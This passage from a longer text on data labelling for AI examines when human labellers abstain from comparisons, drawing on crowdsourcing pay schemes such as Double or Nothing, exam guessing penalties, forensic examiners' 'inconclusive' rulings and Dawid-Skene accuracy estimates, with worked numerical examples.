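| 1 | 580 | 22 | 398 | 96% |
| 2 | 732 | 33 | 235 | 96% |
| 3 | 660 | 73 | 267 | 90% |
| 4 | 425 | 89 | 486 | 83% |
| 5 | 741 | 47 | 212 | 94% |

Together they were unsure 32 per cent of the time, and 92 per cent of the answers they gave were right. The first and fourth people chose "unsure" most often, yet one had the best selective accuracy and the other the worst.

Every labeller could answer "unsure", so the counts don't show how much that option helped. If all 1,598 unsure replies had been blind guesses among four topics, overall accuracy would have been about 71 per cent. If half of those guesses had been right, it would have been about 79 per cent, and the guesses could have added some information to a majority vote.

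Zhong and colleagues compared the two formats only in simulations. Each of ten simulated labellers was right at least 90 per cent of the time in one area and 50 to 60 per cent of the time elsewhere. When allowed to abstain, they always did so outside their own area. The simulated learning systems received far fewer wrong labels as a result, but that follows from the assumption that labellers know exactly where their knowledge ends. The researchers acknowledge that their method could work less well if people are falsely confident.

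In *Learning with Unsure Responses*, Takeoka, Dong and Oyamada (2020) had five people classify photographs of dogs and wolves, with the option of answering "unsure". They chose it 15.6 per cent of the time. The three who judged all 400 photographs chose it 37, 45 and 123 times, so one person abstained about three times as often as each of the other two on the same pictures.

Takeoka and colleagues conclude that people are unsure about items close to the boundary between two classes, but their data support a weaker claim. The 40 per cent of photographs nearest the boundary received 51 per cent of the "unsure" replies, so nearly half concerned photographs further away. A developer who assumed that every "unsure" marks a borderline item would often be wrong.

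### When abstentions save money

Abstentions cost money if the developer pays for them, and Ding and Zhou (2016), in *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option*, worked out when the cost is worthwhile. They assume that every response costs the same, including "unsure", and that a majority vote decides each item. If workers are right with average probability μ, the number of responses needed for a reliable majority is roughly proportional to

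1 / (2μ − 1)²

Now suppose that only workers with an accuracy of at least T answer, and that they make up a share η of the crowd. The number of responses is then roughly proportional to

1 / ((2T − 1)² η)

Better answers reduce this number, but a small η increases it, because the developer pays for more abstentions.

If two crowds are each right 70 per cent of the time on average, the first formula, which assumes no abstention, gives 1 / 0.4², or 6.25, for both. Suppose half the workers in one crowd are right 90 per cent of the time and the other half guess. If the guessers abstain, the second formula gives 1 / (0.8² × 0.5), or 3.1, so the cost falls by about half. In the other crowd, half the workers are right 75 per cent of the time and half 65 per cent. If the weaker half abstain, the second formula gives 1 / (0.5² × 0.5), or 8, so abstention makes labelling more expensive. Both formulas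 leave out constants, but the comparison shows why the option to abstain is most useful when workers differ greatly in ability.

A crowd with a few pharmacists and many people guessing about warfarin would resemble the first example. A crowd whose members all know a similar, small amount about it would resemble the second, and the developer might do better to collect everyone's hunches.

Ding and Zhou tested their analysis on simulated crowds that were right 52 per cent of the time on average. The option to abstain reduced the number of workers needed, most of all in the crowd with the widest range of ability. The analysis assumes that confidence and ability go together, which is doubtful when a fluent wrong answer makes non-experts confident.

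If "unsure" paid nothing, workers would guess. Ding and Zhou therefore suggest paying 1 for an answer that matches the majority, nothing for one that doesn't, and T for "unsure". A worker who is right with probability c, and expects the majority to be right, expects to earn c by answering. She therefore earns more on average by answering than by choosing "unsure" only if c is greater than T.

Paying labellers for agreeing with each other requires no test items, but a pharmacist who suspects that most labellers will prefer a fluent but wrong answer about warfarin can earn more by choosing it too.

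### A bonus that multiplies

*Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) proposes a bonus scheme based on test items with known answers, hidden among the other items. The worker starts with a small bonus. On each test item, a right answer multiplies the bonus by 1/T, a skip leaves it unchanged, and a wrong answer cuts it to zero. The client chooses T, the minimum confidence a worker should have before answering.

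Suppose that the bonus is currently B and the worker thinks that her preferred answer is right with probability p. If she skips, she keeps B. If she answers, she can expect

p × B/T + (1 − p) × 0 = B × p/T

This exceeds B only when p exceeds T. Because the bonus is a product, her results on other test items multiply both sides of the comparison by the same amount, if her chances of being right on different items are independent. She can therefore decide about each item separately. As she doesn't know which items are tests, she should use the same threshold for all of them.

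In a pairwise comparison with one better output, T must be greater than 0.5 for skipping to pay more than a blind guess. A labeller's probabilities for the two outputs add up to 1, so the preferred output always has a probability of at least 0.5. If T is 0.5, a right answer doubles the bonus, so a coin toss is worth an average of 0.5 × 2 = 1 times the current bonus, the same as skipping. If T is 0.4, a right answer multiplies the bonus by 2.5, so a labeller who has no idea which output is better would earn 1.25 times as much on average by guessing as by skipping.

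If T is 0.75, a right answer multiplies the bonus by 4/3. With three test items and a maximum bonus of 64 cents, the starting bonus is 64 × 0.75³, or 27 cents. Successive right answers raise it to 36, 48 and then 64 cents. Suppose a labeller is 90 per cent sure about the first item, 80 per cent about the second and 60 per cent about the third.

| What she does | Calculation | Expected bonus |
|---|---|---|
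| Skips all three | 27 | 27.0 cents |
| Answers the first | 27 × 0.9/0.75 | 32.4 cents |
| Answers the first two | 32.4 × 0.8/0.75 | 34.6 cents |
| Answers all three | 34.6 × 0.6/0.75 | 27.6 cents |

The labeller does best by answering the two items on which her confidence is above 75 per cent. Wen and colleagues' pay scheme, by contrast, rewarded labellers for saying they were certain.

Shah and Zhou prove that no rule milder than losing the whole bonus for one mistake can encourage people to skip at the right point while also paying no bonus to a worker whose every attempted test answer is wrong. They call this second condition "no free lunch".

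The proof starts with a worker whose confidence is exactly T. She must expect the same pay from answering and skipping, or she would switch between them at some other level of confidence. For every test item, then,

T × (pay if right) + (1 − T) × (pay if wrong) = pay if skipped

Under the no-free-lunch condition, a labeller who gets one test item wrong and skips the rest earns nothing. If she answers one of the skipped items instead, the right-hand side of the equation is still zero. Pay can't be negative, so both amounts on the left must also be zero, and she earns nothing even if her second answer is right. Repeating the argument for each remaining item shows that one mistake must remove the whole bonus. Once a wrong answer pays nothing, the equation also requires a right answer to pay 1/T times as much as a skip.

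A simpler rule would add up separate payments. In the example with three test items, each right answer could earn 21.3 cents, each skip 16 cents and each mistake nothing. Workers would still do best to skip when they are less than 75 per cent confident. But someone who skips everything would get 48 cents instead of 27, and someone who answers at random would earn 32 cents on average instead of 8.

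The multiplying rule makes luck matter more. In one of Shah and Zhou's tasks, the bonus started at a fifth of a cent and doubled with each right answer on eight test items, up to about 51 cents. Someone who answered all eight, with a 90 per cent chance of being right on each, would have a 43 per cent chance of the full bonus and would otherwise get no bonus.

A cautious worker may therefore skip items that the client wants her to answer. Suppose the value she places on a bonus rises with its square root, so that quadrupling the money only doubles its value to her. With T at 0.75, she will answer only if p × √(4/3) is greater than 1, so she must be about 87 per cent sure. Shah and Zhou's corrected rule for workers like her would multiply the bonus by (4/3)², or 1.78, for a right answer. But under that rule, someone who maximises expected pay would answer whenever she was more than 56 per cent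 sure. No single rule can make both workers abstain only when they are below 75 per cent sure.

Shah and Zhou think it is reasonable to assume that workers maximise their expected pay, because workers do many small tasks a day and their luck soon averages out. That is more convincing for full-time workers than for occasional ones. Another reason to doubt the assumption is Brown and Pope's finding that Mechanical Turk workers said "don't know" to things they knew. A rule that takes away the whole bonus for one mistake might strengthen that habit.

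The rule also depends on how sure people feel. A labeller who is wrongly 90 per cent sure that ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin will answer rather than abstain. She will learn that she was wrong only if the pair is a test item and someone tells her why she lost her bonus. The developer must also pay an expert to determine the right answers to the test items, and can't use the rule for comparisons that have no right answer.

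### Nine tasks on Mechanical Turk

Shah and Zhou tried the rule on Mechanical Turk in 2013. Five of their nine tasks were multiple-choice: recognising the Golden Gate Bridge, dog breeds, flags, national leaders and textures. In the other four, workers transcribed number plates, audio clips and two blurred texts. For each task, 35 workers used each of three interfaces, making 945 completed tasks in all.

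The first interface had no skip option and paid a fixed amount for each correct answer to a test item. The second added an "I'm not sure" option and the multiplying bonus. The third also asked workers whether they were "absolutely sure" or "moderately sure" of each answer.

Workers who could skip questions made far fewer mistakes on the ones they answered, and the total cost was similar or lower in most tasks. But accuracy on answered questions can rise simply because people skip the hard ones, so fewer mistakes there don't show that the data as a whole are better.

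To check this, Shah and Zhou repeatedly drew groups of 3 to 11 workers and took a majority vote on each multiple-choice question. In most cases, groups that could skip questions still made fewer errors than groups that couldn't, often at most half as many. This is the best evidence from these experiments that an abstention option can improve the final labels.

It isn't clear how much the skip option contributed, because the researchers changed the pay rule at the same time. To separate the two, they would have needed to test each pay rule with and without the option. Shah and Zhou say they didn't expect workers to understand the rule fully in such a short time, or moderately different amounts to change the results much. The option and the warning that one wrong answer would wipe out the bonus may therefore have produced much of the effect. The theoretical guarantee matters more over months,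 when workers have time to find ways to game a pay scheme.

With the third interface, workers could record a weak preference without claiming to be certain. In the bridge task, a right answer marked "absolutely sure" multiplied the bonus by 1.5 and a wrong one cut it to zero. A right answer marked "moderately sure" multiplied it by 1.4 and a wrong one halved it. "Moderately sure" is better than skipping when

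1.4p + 0.5(1 − p) > 1

which is true when p is above 0.56. "Absolutely sure" becomes the better choice when 1.5p is greater than 1.4p + 0.5(1 − p), or when p is above 0.83. A worker who was 70 per cent sure would therefore have given an answer that a strict skip rule might have lost. Workers were right more often when they claimed more confidence. The format resembles the one that Cattell and Fullerton preferred for perception experiments.

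Abstaining was probably easier in these tasks than in comparisons of AI outputs. People who can't name a dog's breed usually know they can't, and a photograph, unlike many AI outputs, doesn't come with a fluent explanation that makes them feel sure.

### Penalties in exams

Examiners have a similar problem with guessing, and some deduct marks for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 mark, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer loses w marks, a candidate who is right with probability p can expect p − (1 − p)w marks from answering. This is positive when

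p > w / (1 + w)

With a quarter-mark penalty, the threshold is 0.20, which is the chance of guessing correctly among five options. A candidate who can rule out even one option gains on average by answering. A threshold of 0.75 would require a penalty of 3 marks.

In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, Baldiga (2014) tested how 406 men and women in the Boston area responded to penalties for wrong answers, using practice questions from an American history exam. With no penalty, everyone answered every question. When wrong answers lost marks, women answered significantly fewer questions than men, although the two groups didn't differ in knowledge or confidence.

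Differences in risk attitudes explained less than half of the gap. People who skipped questions also scored significantly worse than others with the same knowledge, so at least some of the questions they skipped were worth attempting. This fits Mondak's argument that cautious people can seem to know less than they do.

Rewards for leaving a question blank can have a similar effect. In *Brave boys and play-it-safe girls*, Iriberri and Rey-Biel (2021) analysed about 10,000 multiple-choice maths tests. Wrong answers always scored zero, while blanks scored zero on half of the questions and one point on the other half. Women left significantly more questions blank than men when blanks earned a point. Every participant faced both scoring rules, so a general habit of leaving questions blank is an unlikely explanation. Ding and Zhou's payment for "unsure" works in much the same way and might also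 affect some labellers more than others.

Willingness to guess can also vary by subject. Atwater and Saygin (2020) found that on Turkey's college admissions test, which penalises wrong answers, women skipped significantly more questions than men in the quantitative track, with no significant difference in the other tracks. The published version, *Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests*, reports that among students in the quantitative track, the gap was larger in maths and on harder questions. In literature, men skipped more.

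The students' beliefs about their own ability partly explained why the gap reversed between subjects. A general dislike of risk would not by itself reverse it. A labeller might similarly abstain too readily on medical questions and too rarely on legal ones, depending on how good she thinks she is at each. A developer who measured her caution in one subject couldn't safely assume she would be as cautious in another.

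### "Inconclusive" as a professional answer

Firearms examiners compare marks on pairs of bullets or cartridge cases to judge whether the same gun fired both. They can answer "identification" (the same gun), "elimination" (different guns) or "inconclusive". They are experts, so their error rates are weak evidence about non-experts, but their work shows how people abstain when their profession accepts abstention as a normal answer.

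Researchers test forensic examiners in black-box studies, so called because they measure only the examiners' decisions and not the reasoning behind them. *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* explains that the researchers know whether each pair has a common source, but the examiners don't.

*Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022), one of the largest studies of its kind, reports 8,640 comparisons by 173 volunteer examiners. The estimated false-positive rate, for matching items from different guns, was 0.66 per cent for bullets and 0.93 per cent for cartridge cases. The estimated false-negative rate, for wrongly ruling out the same gun, was 2.87 per cent for bullets and 1.87 per cent for cartridge cases. A small number of examiners made most of the mistakes, so the averages don't describe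 every examiner equally well.

*Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* tested 228 trained examiners. Their definite decisions were rarely wrong, but they abstained on a substantial share of comparisons by calling them inconclusive. They abstained more often when the cartridge cases came from different guns.

Examiners who volunteer for a study know that they are being tested. Houston's forensic laboratory avoided this by mixing mock cases into its normal work for about five and a half years. *Blind testing in firearms* reports that examiners reached the right conclusion in about 60 per cent of comparisons and called about 40 per cent inconclusive, so few, if any, of their conclusions were wrong. They called 31 per cent of pairs from the same gun inconclusive, compared with 74 per cent of pairs from different guns.

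Professional rules help to explain the difference. A Houston examiner can report an elimination only if they consider it practically impossible that one gun fired both items. But one gun can leave different marks if the ammunition or the condition of its barrel changes. So when two items share general features such as calibre, differences in the finer marks may not be enough to rule out a common source. In the terms of perception research, the examiners' undecided zone is off-centre, at least partly because of this standard.

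Google's rule against skipping specialist prompts is nearly the opposite of letting examiners answer "inconclusive". An examiner may be doing her job properly when she gives that answer on 40 per cent of comparisons, but a contractor who skipped as many prompts could be breaking the rules. Their abstention rates would therefore reflect the rules more than what either person knows.

Forensic scientists disagree about whether an inconclusive answer can be an error. Some argue that it can't, because the examiner has claimed nothing false. Others reply that two bullets either came from the same gun or didn't, and an examiner who can't decide when the marks are clear has failed at the task. If inconclusive answers never count as errors, an examiner could also keep a perfect record by declining every difficult pair.

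The way inconclusive answers are counted has a large effect on the reported error rate. Suppose examiners compare 1,000 pairs of cartridge cases, each pair fired from different guns. They call 740 pairs inconclusive, correctly rule out a match in 250 and wrongly declare a match in 10. The false-positive rate is 1 per cent of all comparisons but 3.8 per cent of definite answers. If inconclusive answers count as errors, the error rate is 75 per cent. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* reports that including inconclusive answers markedly reduced its measures of accuracy.

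Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, propose separating two questions that a single error rate combines. Method conformance is whether the examiner followed the procedure, and method performance is how well the method distinguishes pairs with a common source from pairs without one. An examiner who follows a strict procedure and answers "inconclusive" has conformed to the method, even if the method is of little use for that kind of pair.

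An inconclusive answer can also give some information about the pair. In Houston, it was about 2.4 times (74/31) as likely for a pair from different guns as for a pair from the same gun. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* likewise reports that an inconclusive answer in its study made it more likely that the cartridge cases came from different guns. The answer would give no such information if examiners were equally inconclusive about both kinds of pair.

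The same distinction would be useful for AI labelling. A labeller who doesn't know about blood thinners and presses "cannot tell" has followed her instructions, so the developer shouldn't mark the answer as her mistake. But if most labellers do the same, the process has performed badly on that question, even though nobody did anything wrong.

Written rules don't completely determine the threshold. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* of forensic evidence, according to the paper of that title, which notes that little is known about where examiners set their thresholds in real cases. It considers examiners who need less evidence to declare a match when the rest of the case against a suspect seems strong. They usually learn about the case from police and prosecutors, who may leave things out, and a lower threshold puts innocent suspects at greater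 risk. The paper argues that examiners who do this should at least disclose it.

Fingerprint examiners, who also compare pairs, sometimes change their decisions about the same prints. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* cites earlier studies in which this happened, sometimes without any biasing information.

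## Inferring a labeller's competence from when they abstain

Caution, pay and workplace rules all affect how often people abstain, so you can't tell how much a labeller knows from her abstention rate alone. In the indecision model from perception research, a labeller abstains when the difference she perceives between two outputs is small enough to fall within her undecided zone. Her sensitivity is the average difference she perceives between the better and the worse output. Labellers with very different sensitivity can abstain equally often if their undecided zones also differ.

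| Sensitivity | Boundaries | Abstains | Right | Wrong | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.39 and 0.39 | 22% | 39% | 39% | 50% |
| 1 | −0.5 and 0.5 | 22% | 64% | 14% | 82% |
| 2 | −1 and 1 | 22% | 76% | 2% | 98% |

The labeller with zero sensitivity does no better than chance when she names a winner, while the one with a sensitivity of 2 is almost always right. Collecting more pairs of the same kind would only make the 22 per cent figure more precise.

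Abstentions can be rarest where people are least accurate. For *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026) hired freelancers through Upwork to sort three sets of 3,000 texts into categories and told them to enter 0 if they were unsure. On complaints about financial products, accuracy averaged about 79 per cent and the workers abstained on 7.9 per cent of the texts. The figures were about 74 and 3.4 per cent for news articles, and about 57 and 3.0 per cent for the genres of film plots. Different people sorted each set, and people may be more willing to label a film's genre than a financial complaint, so the comparison can't show that ignorance makes people abstain less. But a developer can't take a low abstention rate as a sign of accuracy.

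### Free and forced answers to the same questions

A developer can learn more by also finding out what a labeller would have chosen if she hadn't abstained. *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1996) uses this approach to study memory. In its model, a person thinks of her best answer to a question, judges how likely it is to be right, and gives it only if that probability reaches her threshold.

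In the first experiment, 71 students at the University of Haifa took a 60-question general-knowledge test, either writing their own answers or choosing from five options. They first had to answer every question and estimate the probability that each answer was right. They then took the test again for money and could leave questions blank. Only 1.1 per cent of their answers changed, so the first round is a good record of the answers they withheld in the second.

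The method measures knowledge, monitoring and willingness to answer separately. Knowledge is the share of questions a person gets right when she has to answer them all. To measure monitoring, an analyst matches every right answer with every wrong one. If C is the number of matches in which the right answer has the higher confidence, and D is the number in which the wrong answer does, then

gamma = (C − D) / (C + D)

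Gamma is 1 if a labeller is always surer of her right answers than of her wrong ones, 0 if her confidence doesn't predict whether she is right, and negative if she tends to be surer of her wrong answers.

A labeller's willingness to answer is the confidence threshold above which she answers rather than abstains. For each student, Koriat and Goldsmith tested every confidence level the student had used as a possible threshold, and kept the one that best matched which questions the student answered. These thresholds accounted for 92 per cent of the students' decisions to answer a question or leave it blank.

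Students answering five-option questions were right 63.5 per cent of the time when they had to answer every one. When they could leave questions blank and the penalty for a wrong answer equalled the reward for a right one, they answered a little over half and got 84.4 per cent of those right. When the penalty was ten times as large, they answered slightly under half and got 91.1 per cent right. The figures for the smaller penalty imply that they would have been right on about 37 per cent of the questions they left blank. Blind guessing would have got 20 per cent right, so they had some knowledge of the questions they skipped.

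These students' average gamma correlation was 0.68 between confidence and correctness, and 0.93 between confidence and the decision to answer. They relied on their confidence more than its accuracy justified, presumably because they had no better basis for deciding.

In the second experiment, 30 students wrote answers to 90 questions. Some were deceptive, meaning a wrong answer comes easily to mind. For example, many people confidently name Sydney as the capital of Australia. The students knew fewer answers to the deceptive questions than to ordinary ones, so the researchers combined ordinary and very hard questions into a comparison set that was about as difficult as the deceptive ones.

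| Questions | Right when students had to answer | Right among the answers they chose to give | Approximate share answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.9% | 75.0% | 30% |
| Comparison set | 11.2% | 63.0% | 14% |
| Deceptive | 11.8% | 21.0% | 36% |

The students knew about equally little in the last two rows, but they answered more than twice as many of the deceptive questions and got most of them wrong. (The last column is a rough calculation from the published averages.) Their thresholds for answering were similar, at 0.68 for ordinary questions and 0.63 for deceptive ones, so recklessness doesn't explain the difference. The difference was in their monitoring, which had a gamma of 0.90 on ordinary questions and 0.26 on deceptive ones.

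The warfarin pair includes a fluent wrong answer, so it is probably more like the question about Australia than a hard question that brings nothing to mind. If so, non-experts may abstain least on some of the pairs they are most likely to get wrong. *Processes leading to confidence and accuracy in sentence recognition* (2006) reports that high confidence went with low accuracy on deceptive sentences in a recognition test. People who abstained when unsure about such sentences would withhold their better answers.

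Comparing free and forced answers can also show why two groups differ. In *Memory, monitoring, and control in the attainment of memory accuracy*, Sahakyan and Kelley (2003) found that younger and older adults both became more accurate when they could decline to answer, but the older adults gave up more right answers. The researchers attributed this to weaker monitoring.

A labelling project could use the same method by asking for a confidence rating on every pair and a best guess from anyone who presses "cannot tell". It would need known right answers for at least some pairs. It should also ask everyone the questions in the same order. In Koriat and Goldsmith's second experiment, students who took the forced test first had an average threshold of 0.75 on the test that allowed blanks, compared with 0.56 for students who took the tests in the opposite order.

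Labellers have more trouble judging whether their answers are right when they choose between two outputs than when they answer an open question, because even blind guesses will be right half the time. Koriat and Goldsmith make this point about guessing on their five-option test, where the average gamma correlation between students' confidence and correctness was 0.68, compared with 0.87 when students wrote their own answers.

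### Selective accuracy and coverage

Two labellers may need different levels of confidence before they give a verdict, so comparing their accuracy only on the verdicts they chose to give can be misleading. If both have also given verdicts without the option to abstain and rated their confidence in each, an analyst can sort each labeller's verdicts by confidence and compare the two labellers' accuracy on their most confident quarter, their most confident half, and so on.

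Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each judge 100 pairs with known answers, and each gets 70 right.

| Most confident verdicts kept | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 24 right (96%) | 18 right (72%) | 15 right (60%) |
| 50 | 43 right (86%) | 36 right (72%) | 32 right (64%) |
| 75 | 58 right (77%) | 53 right (71%) | 50 right (67%) |
| 100 | 70 right (70%) | 70 right (70%) | 70 right (70%) |
| Gamma | 0.60 | 0.06 | −0.25 |

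On a graph of selective accuracy against coverage, all three curves would meet at 70 per cent accuracy at full coverage, because the labellers are equally knowledgeable. Ana's accuracy rises steeply as coverage falls, so her abstentions would remove many of her mistakes. Ben's curve is nearly flat, so his abstentions would reduce the number of verdicts and barely improve their accuracy. Carla is more confident in her mistakes than in her correct verdicts, so letting her abstain when unsure would make her remaining verdicts less accurate. How often each labeller abstains determines only their position on their own curve.

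*No Special K!* (2007) uses a related measure from signal detection theory to study how people decide whether to answer questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. This approach treats a person's own right answers as the signal to detect. At 75 per cent coverage, Ana gives 83 per cent of her right verdicts and 57 per cent of her wrong ones. Ben gives 76 per cent of his right verdicts and 73 per cent of his wrong ones, so he hardly distinguishes right from wrong verdicts.

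A curve can also rise because some subjects are easier. If half of Ana's pairs were about spelling and half about pharmacology, she could produce a steep curve by being sure about spelling, even if she could not tell which of her pharmacology verdicts were right. A separate curve for each subject would avoid this but require a lot of data. With 25 verdicts, an accuracy of 72 per cent has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

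### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

All of this requires known answers, which most preference datasets lack. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to use only people's answers to estimate how often each person is right. They developed it to work out patients' true answers to questions from inconsistent records, and it is now the standard model for crowd labelling.

In the simplest version, each labeller has one probability p of being right, whichever output is better. Let her edge be 2p − 1, so that it is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is never wrong. If errors are independent, two labellers' agreement rate is linked to their edges by

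2 × agreement − 1 = (one edge) × (the other edge)

Suppose Dev and Ella agree on 74 per cent of pairs, Dev and Finn on 58 per cent, and Ella and Finn on 56 per cent. The products of their edges are then 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the two products that include Dev and dividing by the third gives the square of his edge:

0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64

Dev's edge is therefore 0.8, which means he is right 90 per cent of the time. The same steps give 80 per cent for Ella and 60 per cent for Finn. Like all estimates based on agreement alone, these assume that labellers are usually right.

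These estimates also determine how much each vote should count. If Dev prefers the first output while Ella and Finn prefer the second, Dev's vote gives odds of 9 to 1 for the first, while Ella's gives 4 to 1 and Finn's 1.5 to 1 for the second. Multiplying Ella's and Finn's odds gives 6 to 1 for the second output, so the combined odds are 9 to 6 for the first. It therefore has a 60 per cent chance of being better, even though it lost the vote.

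With more labellers, software usually finds the estimates iteratively, as *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (2018) explains. It can start from the majority verdict on each item. It then estimates every labeller's error rates, uses them to recalculate the probability that each answer is correct, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

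The full model gives each labeller a table, called a confusion matrix, that shows how often she gives each possible verdict for each correct verdict. A developer can include abstention by adding a column for it.

| Labeller and better answer | Chooses short | Chooses long | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gita, short answer better | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Gita, long answer better | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Hugo, short answer better | 40% | 20% | 40% |
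| Hugo, long answer better | 5% | 85% | 10% |

Gita abstains equally often whichever answer is better, so her abstentions are not evidence for either answer. Hugo likes long answers and hesitates when something seems wrong with one. He is four times as likely to abstain when the short answer is better, so his abstention is 4-to-1 evidence for the short answer. This is nearly as strong as the evidence from his vote for a long answer, which favours that answer by 85 to 20, or 4.25 to 1. The Houston firearms examiners' inconclusive answers gave weaker evidence of the same kind.

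Most methods don't infer a labeller's competence from when they abstain. *Blind Multiclass Ensemble Classification* (2017) estimates labellers' error rates only from the answers they gave. In *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019), each verdict has a set probability of being observed, regardless of what the verdict is. *Binary Classification with Positive Labeling Sources* (2022), which covers automatic labelling rules, counts abstentions as negative verdicts so that existing models can run.

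With two possible winners, adding a column for abstention also raises the number of values the full model must estimate for each labeller from two to four. The number of possible errors grows quickly with the number of categories, and *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that the full model often overfits small datasets, treating chance patterns as real ones.

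### Whether an abstention reflects the pair or the person

Even with an abstention column, the basic model assumes that Gita is as likely to abstain on an easy pair as on a hard one with the same winner. If eight people abstain on one pair and none on another, the model cannot represent the difference in difficulty. *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling* (2016) describes an extension by Khetan and Oh that has a number for each question as well as one for each worker. A developer could extend the abstention model in the same way.

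Abstention varied with both the worker and the difficulty of the complaint in the data on financial complaints that Totakura and colleagues collected. *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention* (Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan, 2026) reports that the ten workers' abstention rates ranged from about 3 to 25 per cent on the same complaints. The rate also rose from 2.8 per cent on the easiest tenth of complaints, as ranked by a computer classifier, to 17.3 per cent on the hardest tenth. An abstention from someone who rarely abstains is therefore better evidence of a hard complaint than one from someone who abstains on a quarter of them.

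Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan also work out when abstentions can help train a classifier. The information in whether a person answers is weighted by r(1 − r), where r is the probability that she answers. This weight is largest when r is 0.5 and falls to zero when she is certain to answer or certain to abstain. An abstention is also useful only to the extent that her general habits don't already explain it.

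If a project gives Gita only hard pairs and Hugo only easy ones, her higher abstention rate could come from the pairs or from her, and more data of that kind won't show which. Giving both labellers a mix of easy and hard pairs makes it possible to compare them.

The practical benefit was small in the paper's simulations. Taking abstentions into account when choosing what to label next clearly helped in only one setting, where it removed 23 per cent of the classifier's avoidable errors but lowered its overall error rate by only about 0.01 percentage points. In a test on the complaints data, the researchers kept people's real abstentions but replaced their answers with the benchmark's, so the results don't show how well the method copes with labellers who are confidently wrong.

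### When labellers share an error

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that labellers' errors are independent given the right answer. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the model a simplified version of reality, but one that has proved very useful. When labellers share errors, the model can rank them in the wrong order.

In the earlier example, a quarter of the pairs are traps, in which the worse answer is more attractive. Non-experts are right on 84 per cent of ordinary pairs but only 16 per cent of traps, so their overall accuracy is 67 per cent. Because they agree with each other 73 per cent of the time, the simple version of the model estimates their accuracy at 84 per cent. A pharmacist who is right on 95 per cent of both kinds of pair would agree with each non-expert only 65 per cent of the time, so the model would estimate her accuracy at 72.5 per cent.

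The model would give the pharmacist's vote less weight than a non-expert's. The verdicts would fit the model perfectly, because the calculation treats the popular answer as the right one. Letting labellers abstain wouldn't necessarily help. A careful non-expert who judged ordinary pairs like the others but abstained on every trap would also get an estimate of 84 per cent. That would be correct for the verdicts she gave, but she would appear no more accurate than the people who got the traps wrong.

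Totakura and colleagues' data contain signs of shared error. All ten workers were wrong on 89 of the 3,000 news articles. If their errors had been independent and equally likely on every article, the expected number would have been far below one. Some articles may have been much harder than others, or the benchmark labels may have been wrong, since a story about an oil company could reasonably count as either world news or business. Someone would have to read the 89 articles to find out. In a labelling project, pairs with known answers would reveal shared errors, provided some of those pairs are designed to mislead labellers.

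### Checks a project could run

Several patterns can help a developer interpret a labeller's abstentions, but each has an innocent explanation.

| Pattern | Reading it supports | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| She abstains more on harder pairs | She notices when she can't judge | Harder pairs are longer, and she runs out of time |
| She abstains equally on easy and hard pairs | She presses the button to save effort | The subject is new to her, so all the pairs are hard |
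| Her guesses after abstaining are right half the time | She had no useful knowledge | She didn't try, having already said she couldn't tell |
| Her guesses after abstaining are right much more than half the time | She knows more than her abstentions suggest | She guessed the longer answer, which happened to be right |
| She names a winner between identical outputs | She avoids admitting that she can't choose | She assumed there had to be a difference |
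| She prefers the output with a planted error | She missed the error and didn't realise she couldn't check | She saw it, but her instructions put helpfulness first |
| She chooses the other output when they swap places | She favours one side when unsure | The outputs are close, and her impression varies |

Inferring a labeller's competence from her abstentions requires a measure of each pair's difficulty that doesn't depend on those abstentions. A classifier's uncertainty is convenient, but a pair that is hard for a classifier may be easy for a person. Disagreement among other labellers is a worse measure, because traps, which lead many labellers to the same wrong answer, can produce as much agreement as ordinary pairs and so look easy.

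Guesses made after abstaining are probably the most useful check on a labeller's caution, but collecting enough of them takes many pairs. Peirce was right on 62 per cent of the judgements in which he had no confidence. Distinguishing that rate from 50 per cent takes about 183 guesses, by the formula Lee used for arena votes. A labeller who abstains on 22 per cent of pairs would have to judge more than 800 pairs with known answers to produce that many guesses. Most projects could therefore run this check more easily on a group of labellers than on one person.

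In theory, the three labellers at the start of this section could be told apart by how often they abstain on pairs of equal quality. Their undecided zones imply that they would abstain on 22, 28 and 52 per cent of such pairs, respectively, although they all abstain on 22 per cent of ordinary pairs. The larger the gap between a labeller's two rates, the more of the real differences that labeller can perceive. But distinguishing 28 from 22 per cent would take more than a thousand pairs of each kind.

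Exact copies are also a poor test of knowledge when the outputs are texts. A labeller who knows nothing about warfarin can see that two answers about it are identical and correctly call a tie. Two differently worded answers of equal quality would be a better test, if specialists can agree on what counts as equal.

Planted errors work best when some take more knowledge to spot than others. A labeller might see one pair in which an answer gets a simple sum wrong, and another in which an answer gives the wrong advice about a medicine. If she spots the wrong sum and abstains on the medicine, she probably knows what she can check. Changing only the fact leaves both versions equally fluent, so to find out whether fluency misleads her, the developer also has to make the wrong version more polished or detailed.

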